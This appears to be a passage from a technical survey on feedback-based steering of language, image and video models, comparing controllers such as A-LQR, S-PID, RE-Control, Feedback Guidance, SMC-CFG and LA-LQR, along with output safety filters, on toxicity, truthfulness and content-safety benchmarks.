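Reusing the gains makes sense only if a layer's Jacobian is similar from one prompt to another. Skifstad and colleagues sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and found the few output directions that each one stretches most. They then scored how well these sets of directions agreed between pairs of Jacobians, from 0 to 1, with random matrices as a baseline for chance agreement. With arbitrary prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and were lower in between. With prompts on a single subject, the scores were more even across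 the network, at around 0.5 in the middle layers. Other models showed a similar pattern, and agreement was weaker between prompts of very different kinds, such as code and Japanese text.

This is good evidence of shared structure but weaker evidence that the predictions are accurate. The score compares the directions in which a layer's output varies, regardless of which inputs cause the variation. Two layers would score a perfect 1 if they wrote to the same output direction, even if one responded only to the first coordinate of its input and the other only to the second. Predicting what happens to a push depends on both the input and output directions. The agreement is also lowest in the middle layers, where Cheng and Amo Alonso found that probes start to work well.

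Skifstad and colleagues also tested how errors build up. They prove that the deviation from a target path at any layer is at most the remainder of the initial deviation, plus the remainders of new errors introduced at each earlier layer. The new error at layer i is at most

ε(i) + (L(i)/2)·d(i)²

Here d(i) is the deviation at that layer and L(i) measures the layer's curvature. The term ε(i) arises because the target path consists of averages, and passing one layer's average through the network doesn't exactly produce the next layer's average. If every layer adds at most 0.1, the bound settles at 0.2 when control halves the deviation at each layer, and at 1 when control removes only 10% per layer. Because of the squared term, the linear model quickly becomes unreliable as deviations grow. With L = 0.2, a deviation of 1 can add as much as 0.1, and a deviation of 3 can add as much as 0.9.

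The bound held at every layer in ten runs on Gemma-2-2B. It became looser with adversarial prompts, although tracking remained stable. The curvature values were the largest found in a sample, so a new prompt could exceed them. The theorem also assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation from the target path, while the A-LQR formula responds only to the part along v(k). The bound therefore supports the general approach more than it guarantees A-LQR's performance. As with LiSeCo, it applies to the activations and not the text.

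Two concepts steered with the same c may not appear equally often in the output. Skifstad and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B towards football and churches at once, with the same c for both, and had it continue the phrase "Once upon a time". At c = 1, 61% of the stories involved football and 18% involved churches. At c = 2.5, the shares were 90% and 62%.

### Toxicity, truthfulness and their costs

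The toxicity test was the one described earlier for S-PID. The table gives the share of toxic continuations, with perplexity in brackets.

| Model | No steering | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40% (8.9) | 0.04% (192) | 0.04% (11.9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% (8.95) | 0.80% (11.68) | 0.18% (12.26) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% (9.0) | 0.66% (376) | 0.12% (22.4) |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% (6.7) | 0.66% (8.1) | 0.12% (8.4) |
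| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26% (8.3) | 0.20% (8.8) | 0.14% (9.9) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% (8.3) | 0.60% (8.2) | 0.12% (9.0) |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% (8.6) | 0.28% (8.9) | 0.22% (8.8) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64% (7.7) | 2.32% (6.7) | 1.12% (7.9) |

A-LQR cut toxicity by a factor of at least 17 on every model except the largest, where the reduction was fivefold. Perplexity rose by about a third on the two smallest models and by less than a quarter on most of the others. It more than doubled on Qwen-2.5-3B, and Skifstad and colleagues could not identify why. MMLU scores fell by at most about 2.5 points.

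The same vectors also reduced toxicity on comments from Jigsaw, a different collection of toxic text. Toxicity fell from 8.42% to 0.06% on Llama-3.2-1B, from 7.18% to 0.24% on Llama-3-8B and from 5.92% to 0.58% on Qwen-2.5-3B, again with somewhat higher perplexity. The steering therefore carries over to new prompts. It is less clear whether a different classifier would also rate the outputs as non-toxic, because the one used here was trained on Jigsaw comments.

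Truthfulness was more expensive. The next table gives the combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, with MMLU in brackets.

| Model | No steering | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.2 (29.6) | 58.1 (31.3) | 58.0 (29.8) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 (51.9) | 58.3 (50.8) | 67.8 (48.8) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41.6 (67.8) | 52.1 (63.6) | 60.6 (65.4) |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 (64.7) | 63.0 (64.4) | 63.6 (65.0) |
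| Gemma-2-9B | 41.5 (71.7) | 60.2 (70.1) | 63.8 (70.1) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 (78.8) | 61.5 (75.9) | 76.3 (71.7) |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 (82.8) | 78.5 (79.2) | 84.7 (75.4) |

The largest gain, on Qwen-2.5-32B, came with a loss of more than seven points on MMLU. The model avoided more common misconceptions but answered more exam questions wrongly, so it didn't simply become more truthful. A controller can also score highly without predicting later layers. ODESteer, which uses barrier functions instead, scored 71.6 on Qwen-2.5-14B and lost less than one point on MMLU.

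The gains may be smaller outside TruthfulQA, because Skifstad and colleagues computed the steering directions from true and false answers in its multiple-choice version, which has the same questions as the version they tested on. The overlap applies to S-PID too, so it affects the size of the gains more than the comparison between the two controllers.

### Separating feedback from prediction

S-PID and A-LQR measure the same feature and aim for the same setpoints, but S-PID has no model of later layers. On TruthfulQA with Qwen-2.5-32B, S-PID gained 23 points and A-LQR gained 29. ITI, which adds fixed vectors inside the attention layers, scored two points below the unsteered model. Live measurement and a well-chosen target may therefore explain most of A-LQR's improvement on this model. On Qwen-2.5-14B, S-PID gained only 8 points and A-LQR gained 23, so the relative contributions of measurement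 and prediction vary between models.

The toxicity table compares the methods at the best setting found for each, so differences in tuning can distort the comparison. Skifstad and colleagues also included A-LQR in the sweep on highly toxic prompts described earlier for S-PID. With c between 0.5 and 1.5, S-PID reduced toxicity more than A-LQR did at the same c. For example, on Gemma-2-2B at c = 1, 12.4% of the text remained toxic with A-LQR, against 4.5% with S-PID. This is expected, because A-LQR penalizes effort and therefore stops short of the setpoint, as in the two-layer example. At c = 2, S-PID's text became incoherent on most models, while A-LQR still worked at c = 2.5.

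Equal values of c therefore don't mean equal steering, so comparing the two methods at similar levels of toxicity is more informative. The next table compares A-LQR at c = 2.5 with the S-PID setting closest to it in toxicity. The figures in brackets are the shares of distinct word pairs.

| Model | No steering | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.7% (66%) | 1.0% (40%) | 0.8% (48%) |
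| Gemma-2-2B | 33.2% (62%) | 0.4% (58%) | 1.0% (56%) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 32.0% (63%) | 1.2% (33%) | 2.0% (59%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.7% (69%) | 0.7% (27%) | 1.3% (55%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.7% (65%) | 1.0% (63%) | 1.5% (56%) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 31.3% (76%) | 0.0% (67%) | 0.0% (76%) |

A-LQR preserved more variety on the Llama and Qwen models, by a wide margin on two of them, but S-PID did better on both Gemma models. With milder steering, A-LQR's advantage often disappears. On Llama-3-8B, S-PID at c = 0.5 left 15.0% of the text toxic and kept 72% of word pairs distinct, while A-LQR at c = 1 left 13.2% toxic and kept 61% distinct. Prediction seems to help most when the target is far from the model's normal behaviour, where a controller without prediction has to use large pushes.

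Even this comparison doesn't isolate prediction, because S-PID also has integral and derivative terms and no penalty on effort. A cleaner test would compare A-LQR with a version that replaces every Jacobian with the identity matrix, as if layers left errors unchanged. With equal weights on all directions, K in that version would be a single number at each layer, and every push would point along v. Any advantage of the full A-LQR over this version would come from predicting how the layers change errors.

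The regulator has also been useful outside language. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) applies it to models that generate robot actions.

### Predicting the rest of the answer

A-LQR predicts ahead through the layers that produce one token, but it doesn't predict the text that follows. An answer can start harmlessly and end badly, so some methods train a value function, a small network that estimates from the current activations how the rest of the answer will turn out.

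*Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes RE-Control, which uses a reward model that scores complete answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its value function follows the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an unfinished answer equal to the average value one token later. The value of a complete answer is its reward. If an unfinished answer is equally likely to earn a reward of 1 or 0, its value is 0.5. At each token, RE-Control moves the last layer's activation a few small steps in the direction that raises the predicted value fastest.

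Kong and colleagues compared RE-Control with Static RE, which adds a fixed edit. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than the preferred answer in the dataset. On Vicuna-7B, the share judged better was 57.6% without steering, 64.3% with the fixed edit and 75.6% with RE-Control. On Falcon-7B, the shares were 42.3%, 52.6% and 58.0%. Adding a suitable prompt to RE-Control raised its results to 80.3% on Vicuna-7B and 62.6% on Falcon-7B. These results suggest that a correction works better when it responds to the current answer, although the two methods also differ in how they learn what to add.

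Kong and colleagues trained the value function on answers the model wrote without steering, so its predictions can become less accurate once steering changes what comes next. They kept the steps small to avoid moving the activations far from their original values.

An average can also hide an unsafe step. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, instead train a value function to predict the worst safety score in the rest of the answer. If the scores at the next four steps will be 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, with negative numbers meaning unsafe, the value is already −0.2 at the start, even though the answer ends safely. Their method, BRT-Align, intervenes only when the value falls below a threshold. It then searches a small region around the activation for the change that raises the value most.

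On Llama2-7b, BRT-Align's value function flagged 98.5% of unsafe answers as unsafe, but also 25.0% of safe ones, so in practice its rule of leaving safe text alone would often fail. A simpler version, trained only on how each answer ended, flagged 96.0% of unsafe answers and 16.0% of safe ones. RE-Control's value function, which Karnik and Bansal retrained for the comparison, flagged almost nothing as unsafe.

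These methods require a scoring model, many sample answers and a separately trained network, none of which A-LQR needs, but they measure something closer to what a developer wants to control. A feature strength computed from contrasting prompts may mainly reflect what is already in the text. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* reports that such features poorly predict what a reasoning model will do later. Probes trained on intermediate reasoning steps to predict the outcome identified the most likely behaviour 64% to 91% of the time, which makes them a better target for steering.

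## Does feedback help image and video models?

A diffusion model reworks the whole picture at every denoising step, so a controller can measure the unfinished picture and correct it before the next step. *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback* (Papalampidi, Wiles and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to score how well a noisy picture matches its prompt, then used it to keep the best of four pictures. On the smaller image model, an automatic measure of prompt alignment averaged 37.6 without this selection, 39.7 when the network chose a quarter of the way through, and 43.0 when it chose at the end. The network could judge overall structure early, but it could judge fine details such as lettering only after most of the noise had gone.

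### Classifier-free guidance

Most image models already receive a correction at every step, called classifier-free guidance (CFG). The network makes two predictions for the current noisy picture x, one with the prompt c and one with an empty prompt ∅. The sampler then uses

guided prediction = f(x, ∅) + w·[f(x, c) − f(x, ∅)]

In classifier-free guidance (CFG), a guidance scale w of 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and a larger w exaggerates the prompt's effect. This usually improves the match with the prompt but reduces variety, and high values can oversaturate colours and distort shapes. CFG acts on the network's prediction, and through it on the half-finished picture, rather than on the prompt or the activations.

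Suppose that every picture is either a dog, at −1 on some axis, or a cat, at +1, and that the prompt asks for a cat. The network predicts +1 with the prompt. Without it, the network predicts 2p − 1, the average of the two values weighted by the chance p that the noisy picture is turning into a cat. The difference is 2(1 − p), and with w = 4 the guided predictions are as follows.

| Chance of a cat | Difference between predictions | Guided prediction |
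|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.06 |

While the picture is still ambiguous, guidance aims far beyond any real cat.

*Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Handke and colleagues, 2025) calls CFG open-loop because w does not depend on the current picture. *CFG-Ctrl* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls it a proportional feedback controller with gain w, because the difference that w multiplies does depend on the picture. In the example, that difference behaves like an error and vanishes as the picture becomes a cat. The two papers are describing different quantities. The correction responds to the picture, but its scale, w, is open-loop because nothing measured during the run can show that w is too high or too low for this particular picture. The newer methods try to use feedback to set the scale as well.

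### A scale that follows the sample

Koulischer and colleagues start from an assumption about what the network has learned. They treat its distribution of pictures for a prompt as a mixture, in which a share π follows the prompt and the remaining 1 − π ignores it. Subtracting the second part gives a guidance scale of

w = r / (r − (1 − π))

r is the probability the network assigns to the current picture with the prompt, divided by the probability it assigns without the prompt. With π = 0.85, the value used for text prompts, w is 1.2 when r is 1, 2 when r is 0.3, and 4 when r is 0.2. A cap keeps w from growing without limit as r approaches 0.15.

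The method, Feedback Guidance, updates r after every step:

log r(new) = log r(old) − a·(D_c − D_∅) − δ

D_c and D_∅ are the squared distances from the new picture to the predictions with and without the prompt, and a depends on the noise level. If the picture is closer to the prediction with the prompt than to the one without it, r rises and guidance weakens. For example, if a is 1, D_c is 0.5, D_∅ is 1.5 and δ is 0.3, then r rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and w falls from 4 to 1.6.

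The offset δ compensates for a biased sensor. A picture that follows the network's prediction for the prompt will score well when the same network evaluates it, so without δ, r would keep rising and guidance would never switch on. But δ also lowers r at a preset rate. With the settings for text prompts and 32 steps, δ alone would lower r from 1 to 0.225 in eight steps, which raises w to 3 whatever the picture looks like. The early part of the schedule is therefore largely feedforward.

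Koulischer and colleagues tested the method on EDM2-XS, a small model that generates images of object classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared it with CFG and with limited interval guidance, which applies a fixed scale only at intermediate noise levels. FID and FD-DINOv2 measure how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real images, so lower scores are better. These are the results with a random sampler.

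| Method | Scale responds to the picture? | FID | FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | No | 5.00 | 100.2 |
| Limited interval | No | 3.59 | 88.5 |
| Feedback Guidance | Yes | 3.76 | 89.0 |
| Feedback Guidance with limited interval | Yes | 3.62 | 87.9 |

Feedback Guidance and limited interval guidance, which applies a fixed scale at the right time, both clearly beat CFG. With a deterministic sampler, limited interval guidance again had the better FID (2.31 against 2.50), while Feedback Guidance had the better FD-DINOv2 (75.6 against 77.1). Good timing therefore seems to explain nearly all of the improvement on this task. Feedback Guidance adds almost no computation to CFG because it reuses predictions that CFG already makes. Limited interval guidance can take less computation than either, because it doesn't need the empty-prompt prediction outside its interval.

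Feedback might matter more for text prompts, which vary more in difficulty than object classes do. On 60 prompts for Stable Diffusion 2, the average scale was lowest for images the model had probably memorised, such as "The Starry Night", and highest for very hard descriptions. The scale also differed between samples for the same prompt. Koulischer and colleagues did not measure whether adjusting the scale in this way improved the images.

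### Asking a separate evaluator

Papalampidi and colleagues train separate evaluators for prompt alignment, visual quality, human preference, lettering and counting, so the model doesn't have to evaluate its own output. At each step, the program combines the two CFG predictions using several values of w, scores each result and keeps the best. This search adds only about 1% to the computation because the program computes the two predictions, which take the most computation, only once. Decoding every candidate into a full image before scoring it would add about 400%.

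On smaller models, this search improved both alignment and visual quality, while fixed schedules typically improved one and worsened the other. On Google's Imagen 3, human raters preferred the result to the default in 53.6% and 53.8% of comparisons on two general sets of prompts, 55.5% for images containing text, and 54.1% for counting. A figure of 50% would mean no preference. The gains are small, but they are better evidence for feedback than the ImageNet results because the prompts varied and people judged the images. The search looks only one step ahead, and each family of models needs its own evaluators.

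### A controller that switches

Wang and colleagues keep w fixed and change the difference that it multiplies. Their method, SMC-CFG, borrows from sliding mode control, in which a controller pushes a system towards a chosen path and reverses the push whenever the system crosses it. The desired path here is a steady decay of the difference e between the two predictions. At each step the algorithm computes

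s = (e − e_prev) + λ·e_prev

e(new) = e − k·sign(s)

and then uses e(new) in the CFG formula. It does this separately for every number in the prediction. The previous value, e_prev, already includes the last correction, λ sets the desired path, and k is the size of the push.

In their published settings, Wang and colleagues use λ = 6 and do not scale it by step length, so s is e + 5·e_prev, and its sign is usually just the sign of the difference. With k = 0.1, if the raw difference stays at 0.5, the algorithm reduces it to 0.4 at every step, as if the guidance scale were 20% lower. If the raw difference stays at 0.05, the corrected value alternates between −0.05 and 0.15. Control engineers call this rapid switching "chattering", and Wang and colleagues warn that a large k can cause it.

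Their proof that s reaches zero in finite time assumes that weakening the guidance pushes s back towards zero. In the cat example it does the opposite, because the picture stays ambiguous for longer and the difference shrinks more slowly. The method may therefore work mainly by limiting overshoot. *Lyapunov Guidance* (2026) approaches stability more directly, by requiring some measure of distance from the goal to keep falling. A formula corrects any proposed guidance that would violate this condition.

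Wang and colleagues used three models to generate images for 5,000 captions and compared SMC-CFG with CFG and two recent variants. ImageReward automatically predicts human preference, and higher scores are better.

| Model | FID: CFG | Best variant | SMC-CFG | ImageReward: CFG | Best variant | SMC-CFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 21.4 | 20.3 | 20.0 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
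| FLUX-dev | 27.3 | 26.9 | 26.4 | 0.87 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Qwen-Image | 35.4 | 34.4 | 33.4 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.20 |

SMC-CFG did best throughout this table, but only slightly better than the best variant. On the video model Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, it raised the total score on VBench, a set of automatic video-quality measures, from 0.559 to 0.584. Generating a large image took negligibly longer, at 45.1 seconds instead of 44.8.

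Unequal tuning could explain some of SMC-CFG's gain over CFG. Wang and colleagues chose λ and k for each model by searching on 200 separate examples, but ran CFG at each model's default scale. *Guidance Matters* (2026) adds that ImageReward and similar predictors favour images made with strong guidance, and recommends comparing methods at the same effective scale. On FLUX-dev, SMC-CFG kept improving at scales where CFG had begun to deteriorate. But if the switching term weakens guidance, SMC-CFG applies less guidance than CFG at the same nominal w, which may explain part of its apparent robustness.

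### An adjustable dial without a loop

Some methods for image models get smooth control without measuring any error. In *SteeringDiffusion*, Wu and Summa (2026) adjust the activations of a frozen image model. A small trained network turns the prompt into a short code q, and the code determines a multiplier γ and a shift β for each group of activations h. The method adds

s·f(t)·[γ(q)·h + β(q)]

where s is the strength chosen by the user and f(t) is a fixed schedule that holds the correction back until the later steps, when texture and style form. At s = 0 the model behaves exactly as before. The added term varies with h, but nothing compares h, or the picture, with a setpoint, so this is open-loop control.

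For each artistic style, Wu and Summa trained the small network for about 20 minutes on about 250 images. They compared it with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model through a small set of extra weights, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. "Similarity" means similarity to the unsteered image, and "style shift" means the increase in similarity to Art Nouveau examples.

| Strength s | Similarity | Style shift | Style shift of LoRA at about the same similarity |
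|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| 1.0 | 0.931 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| 1.5 | 0.867 | 0.045 | 0.025 |

In all four styles tested, raising s always increased the average style shift and lowered the average similarity, whereas LoRA's style shift fell again at high strengths. Without the schedule f(t), these effects were no longer consistent in SteeringDiffusion either. SteeringDiffusion raised inference time from 45.2 to 48.9 milliseconds. The results cover only style, and Wu and Summa used automatic measures instead of human judges.

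If the strength setting s has a predictable effect, there is less need for feedback, since a user can find a suitable value once and reuse it. Predictability would also make feedback easier to add, because a program could measure the style of the half-finished picture and adjust s in the right direction.

### From 88 million numbers to 64

A-LQR, the regulator that predicts how later layers will change a correction, needs too much memory to apply directly to video. When the video model Wan2.1-14B generates 41 frames at 480p, the activations at one layer contain 11 × 30 × 52 × 5,120, or 87,859,200, numbers. A Jacobian for that layer would need a row and a column for each number, which would take more than 30 petabytes.

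Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, shrink the problem with a method they call LA-LQR. They write 20 pairs of prompts that differ in the unwanted concept, run the model on them and record the differences in activations at each layer and denoising step. They then find the 64 directions that capture most of these differences and describe each activation by its coordinates along them. A Jacobian between two such descriptions has only 64 × 64 entries. They compute it without building the full matrix, by calculating how the network responds to a change along one direction at a time.

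The projection discards everything outside the 64 directions. For example, suppose the full steering direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the projection keeps only the first coordinate. An activation of (2, 1) has a feature strength of 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, but the controller measures only the 1.6. If it drives the first coordinate to zero, a feature strength of 0.6 remains and the controller registers no error. This is a failure of observability, so raising the gain wouldn't help. Hong and colleagues recommend checking what share of the average difference's squared length survives the projection (64% in this example) and adding directions or prompt pairs if the share is too low. Discarded coordinates can also affect the retained ones at later layers, where they act as a disturbance.

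For pornography, the only concept plotted, 64 directions captured a large portion of the differences at most layers and steps. These directions still take up a lot of storage. At two bytes per number, one set for Wan2.1 takes about 11 gigabytes, and the model needs 12 sets, one for each of three groups of layers at each of four steps.

As in A-LQR, the controller computes its gains in advance and reuses them for every prompt. To justify this, Hong and colleagues computed Jacobians for 20 prompts and found that they varied much less than random matrices. This test is more direct than the one described earlier for language models, which compared only output directions. But random matrices are a weak baseline, and the test covered how activations change from layer to layer, not how they respond to an edit of the text embedding.

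That response matters because the main experiments edit only the text embedding. At every layer, the video activations read the embedding of the prompt through attention, and LA-LQR adds the same vector to every token of that embedding:

u = (c·μ − vᵀz)·K·v

This is A-LQR's control law, except that it now uses 64 coordinates to describe the current video activations z and the steering direction v, and it applies the correction to the text embedding. Later layers read the corrected embedding, so the corrections accumulate, much as they do with integral action. Wan2.1 has 40 layers and runs for four steps, so the controller can correct the embedding 160 times.

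### Safety tests on two video models

Hong and colleagues compared LA-LQR with SAFREE, with Ekin and Gandelsman's fixed embedding edit, and with a method that edits the model's weights. They used harmful prompts from two benchmarks, and GPT-4o judged whether each video contained the unwanted content. The table gives the share of Wan2.1 videos that did.

| Category | Unsteered | SAFREE | Fixed embedding edit | Weight edit | LA-LQR |
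|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright and trademarks | 71.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% | 71.0% | 37.0% |
| Pornography | 50.0% | 36.5% | 47.5% | 50.0% | 9.5% |
| Gore | 42.0% | 27.5% | 31.0% | 39.5% | 14.0% |
| Public figures | 10.5% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Dangerous sequences of actions | 10.9% | 9.1% | 10.9% | 10.9% | 7.3% |
| Published average | 36.9% | 26.1% | 31.9% | 36.3% | 14.6% |

(The five LA-LQR figures actually average 14.2%.) On HunyuanVideo-1.5, the average violation rate fell from 31.5% to 12.2% with LA-LQR and to 28.6% with SAFREE, while the other two methods gave about 33%. LA-LQR removed every violation in the sexual and racism categories. For terrorism, it matched SAFREE and the fixed edit at 24%, while the weight edit did better at 16%, a difference of only two videos in a category of about 25.

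SAFREE, the fixed edit and LA-LQR all change the text embedding. The first two derive their edit from the prompt, while LA-LQR adjusts its edit in response to the video activations as they develop. The results are therefore better evidence about the value of a closed loop than about the best place to intervene.

LA-LQR also changed the videos more than the other methods did. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each video before and after steering, then measured how similar the two descriptions were. On Wan2.1, the average similarity was 0.61 for LA-LQR, 0.67 for SAFREE and 0.79 for the fixed edit. Some loss of similarity is unavoidable, since removing gore from a video changes its description, and a method that leaves a harmful video unchanged gets a high score. But the prompt pairs probably caused some unnecessary change too. In one pair about violence, a gunman firing into a cinema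 audience becomes a man laughing with friends at a comedy, so the steering direction also encodes mood.

Scores for how steady the main subject looks from frame to frame improved slightly on both models, but a video can also score higher because it has less motion. In the animal abuse category on HunyuanVideo-1.5, the score rose from 0.951 to 0.975, while the share of videos with large movements fell from 96% to 59%.

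### What else could explain the difference

The most obvious alternative explanation for LA-LQR's results is that it simply steered harder than the other methods. On Wan2.1, Hong and colleagues set the controller's costs and setpoint separately for different categories, and they kept the weight edit weak because stronger settings produced severe visual artefacts. LA-LQR's lower similarity scores also suggest that it steered harder. This explanation is less convincing for HunyuanVideo-1.5, where they used one setting for all five categories, but they did not match the methods for similarity to the original on either model.

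The methods also edit different tokens. The fixed edit changes only the tokens that a language model selects, and this selection can fail when someone has disguised a harmful request. LA-LQR edits every token, which can by itself make an edit slightly stronger, as it did for images. Comparing LA-LQR with a fixed vector that is added to every token at every layer and step, and tuned to give the same similarity, would show how much the feedback contributes.

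GPT-4o supplied both the safety labels and the descriptions used to compute the similarity scores, so its errors could affect both. The sets of videos also differ between methods. In the racism category, the published percentages and error margins are consistent with 3 violations in 24 videos for the unsteered model but 6 in 45 for SAFREE. Both models were fast versions that need only four denoising steps, and they ran without CFG (a guidance scale of 1), so the results may not carry over to slower models in which CFG also pushes the video towards the harmful prompt.

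There is less evidence on the best place to intervene. In Hong and colleagues' examples of steering Wan2.1 towards the colour red, acting on the video activations alone was more likely to overshoot and cause artefacts than acting on the text embedding. *Pulling The REINS* (2026) steers a video model's internal activations towards safe content, but rescales them afterwards to preserve the statistics that later layers rely on. For image models, *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) compared steering the text encoder, the image network and both. Steering only the text encoder improved safety slightly but made the images worse, and steering only the image network suppressed little of the unsafe content. Steering both gave the best safety without reducing image quality.

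## What can a filter on the output guarantee?

A filter on the output can work without access to the model's weights or activations. The filter's guarantees depend partly on what it does when a check fails.

| Action | When the check runs | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Block a finished answer | After the last token | None |
| Order a new answer | After the last token | Starts again, usually from the same prompt |
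| Stop a stream midway | Every few tokens | Ends the run |
| Change the next token's probabilities | Before each token | The chosen token becomes part of the next input |

Blocking and stopping only control what reaches the user, because the measurement never influences what the model writes. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a filter doesn't determine what the model should write instead. Stopping a stream has a shorter delay than blocking, but the user may already have read part of the answer.

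Requesting a new answer after a failure creates a weak feedback loop around the model. Unless the program adds the reason for the failure to the prompt, the second answer is just another random sample. Changing the model's output probabilities creates a tighter loop if the change depends on a score for the text so far.

### Blocking and retrying

Suppose that 5% of a model's drafts are harmful, and that a filter misses 10% of the harmful drafts and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. For 10,000 drafts, the results are as follows.

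| | Blocked | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless | 190 | 9,310 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 |

The filter blocks 6.4% of the drafts, and 0.53% of the delivered answers are harmful. About 30% of the blocked drafts are harmless. That share rises as harm becomes rarer, and would reach 96% if only 0.1% of drafts were harmful.

Suppose the program requests new drafts until one passes the filter. Every user gets an answer, after 1.07 drafts on average, but 0.53% of delivered answers are still harmful. This holds if every draft has the same 5% chance of being harmful and the filter is equally likely to miss any harmful draft. A draft that passes on the second attempt is then as likely to be harmful as one that passes on the first, because both went through the same filter.

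Retrying can even increase the share of requests that receive a harmful answer, if the harm is concentrated in certain requests. Suppose that 5% of requests always produce harmful drafts, the others never do, and the filter misses 10% of harmful drafts. With a single draft, 0.5% of requests receive a harmful answer. With unlimited retries, the filter eventually misses a draft for each of the harmful requests, so the share rises to 5%. If the system refuses after three rejected drafts, the share is 1.4%.

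Reducing the share of harmful drafts helps more. If steering cut that share from 5% to 1% before filtering, 0.10% of the answers that passed the same filter would be harmful.

### A limit on how fast the score may fall

Control engineers keep robots and cars out of forbidden regions with a control barrier function. This is a safety score h that is zero or higher in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At every step, the controller has to choose an input that satisfies

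h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now)

where γ is between 0 and 1. If h is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, the score can fall to 0.6 at the next step, then to 0.45 and then to 0.34, but it can never drop below zero. A run that starts safe therefore stays safe, provided that an input satisfying the condition always exists. With γ = 1, the rule only forbids negative scores, and with γ = 0 the score may never fall. If a run starts at −0.4, a γ of 0.25 requires at least −0.3 at the next step, so the rule also pushes an unsafe state back towards safety.

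If the planned input would break the rule, the filter replaces it with the closest input that satisfies the rule. Otherwise, it leaves the input unchanged. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes such filters, which adjust a language model's commands before a machine carries them out.

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies the rule to text. Before each token, the filter scores the text with each likely candidate appended, sets the probability of candidates that break the rule to zero, and rescales the others. Suppose the current score h is 0.8, γ is 0.25, and three candidates with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would bring the score to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The filter removes the first candidate, even though the text would still count as safe, and the other two then have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that this is the smallest change that satisfies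 the rule, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

They tested the filter in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025) with Llama 3 8B and 50 openings from Reddit posts. The goal was positive text, and h came from a sentiment classifier. They chose openings that scored as positive but that the unfiltered model continued in a negative or neutral way. GPT-5-mini then rated the texts for naturalness and positiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. (Their paper writes γ for the quantity called 1 − γ here.)

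| γ | Rejected tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| 1 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| 0.6 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| 0.2 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| 0 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

The filter made the text more positive, but banning only the tokens that turn the score negative (γ = 1) worked about as well as the intermediate settings. Limiting how fast the score may fall, which distinguishes a barrier function from a plain ban, therefore showed no clear benefit. With γ = 0, the filter rejected hundreds of candidates for each token it accepted, and one text ended in a string of hashtags such as "#lovely #fun #easter".

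The guarantee covers the classifier's score, but the classifier was trained on complete texts and may misjudge half a sentence. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a filter could cut off at "clumsy". A second version of their filter therefore scores three tokens at a time. When it chose between two acceptable continuations at each step, none of the texts were negative or neutral, compared with 30% for a method that picks the better of two random continuations. The comparison favours the filter because it keeps drawing until two continuations pass, while the other method draws only two.

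### Judging where an answer is heading

Einbinder and colleagues handle unfinished text with a value function, as RE-Control and BRT-Align do. Their function, V, estimates the probability that the finished answer will be safe. At each step, the model may choose only tokens for which V is at least c. If V is exact and such a token always exists, the answer has a probability of at least c of ending safely at every step.

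They also prove a limit on needless interventions. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the share of safe answers that the filter would disturb is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

averaged over the prompts that lead to safe answers. To see why, take 1,000 answers, of which 950 would end safely, and set c at 0.5. If V is exact, at least half of the answers that ever fall below 0.5 end up unsafe. Only 50 answers end up unsafe in total, so at most 50 safe ones can have fallen below 0.5 as well. That is 5.3% of the 950. Raising c to 0.8 raises the limit to 21%.

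In practice, V is a trained estimate, and its errors invalidate both guarantees. Einbinder and colleagues restore the limit on needless interventions by using a separate set of safe answers to choose c, but this doesn't restore the minimum probability of safety. If all the candidates the program draws fall below c, it uses the best of them anyway.

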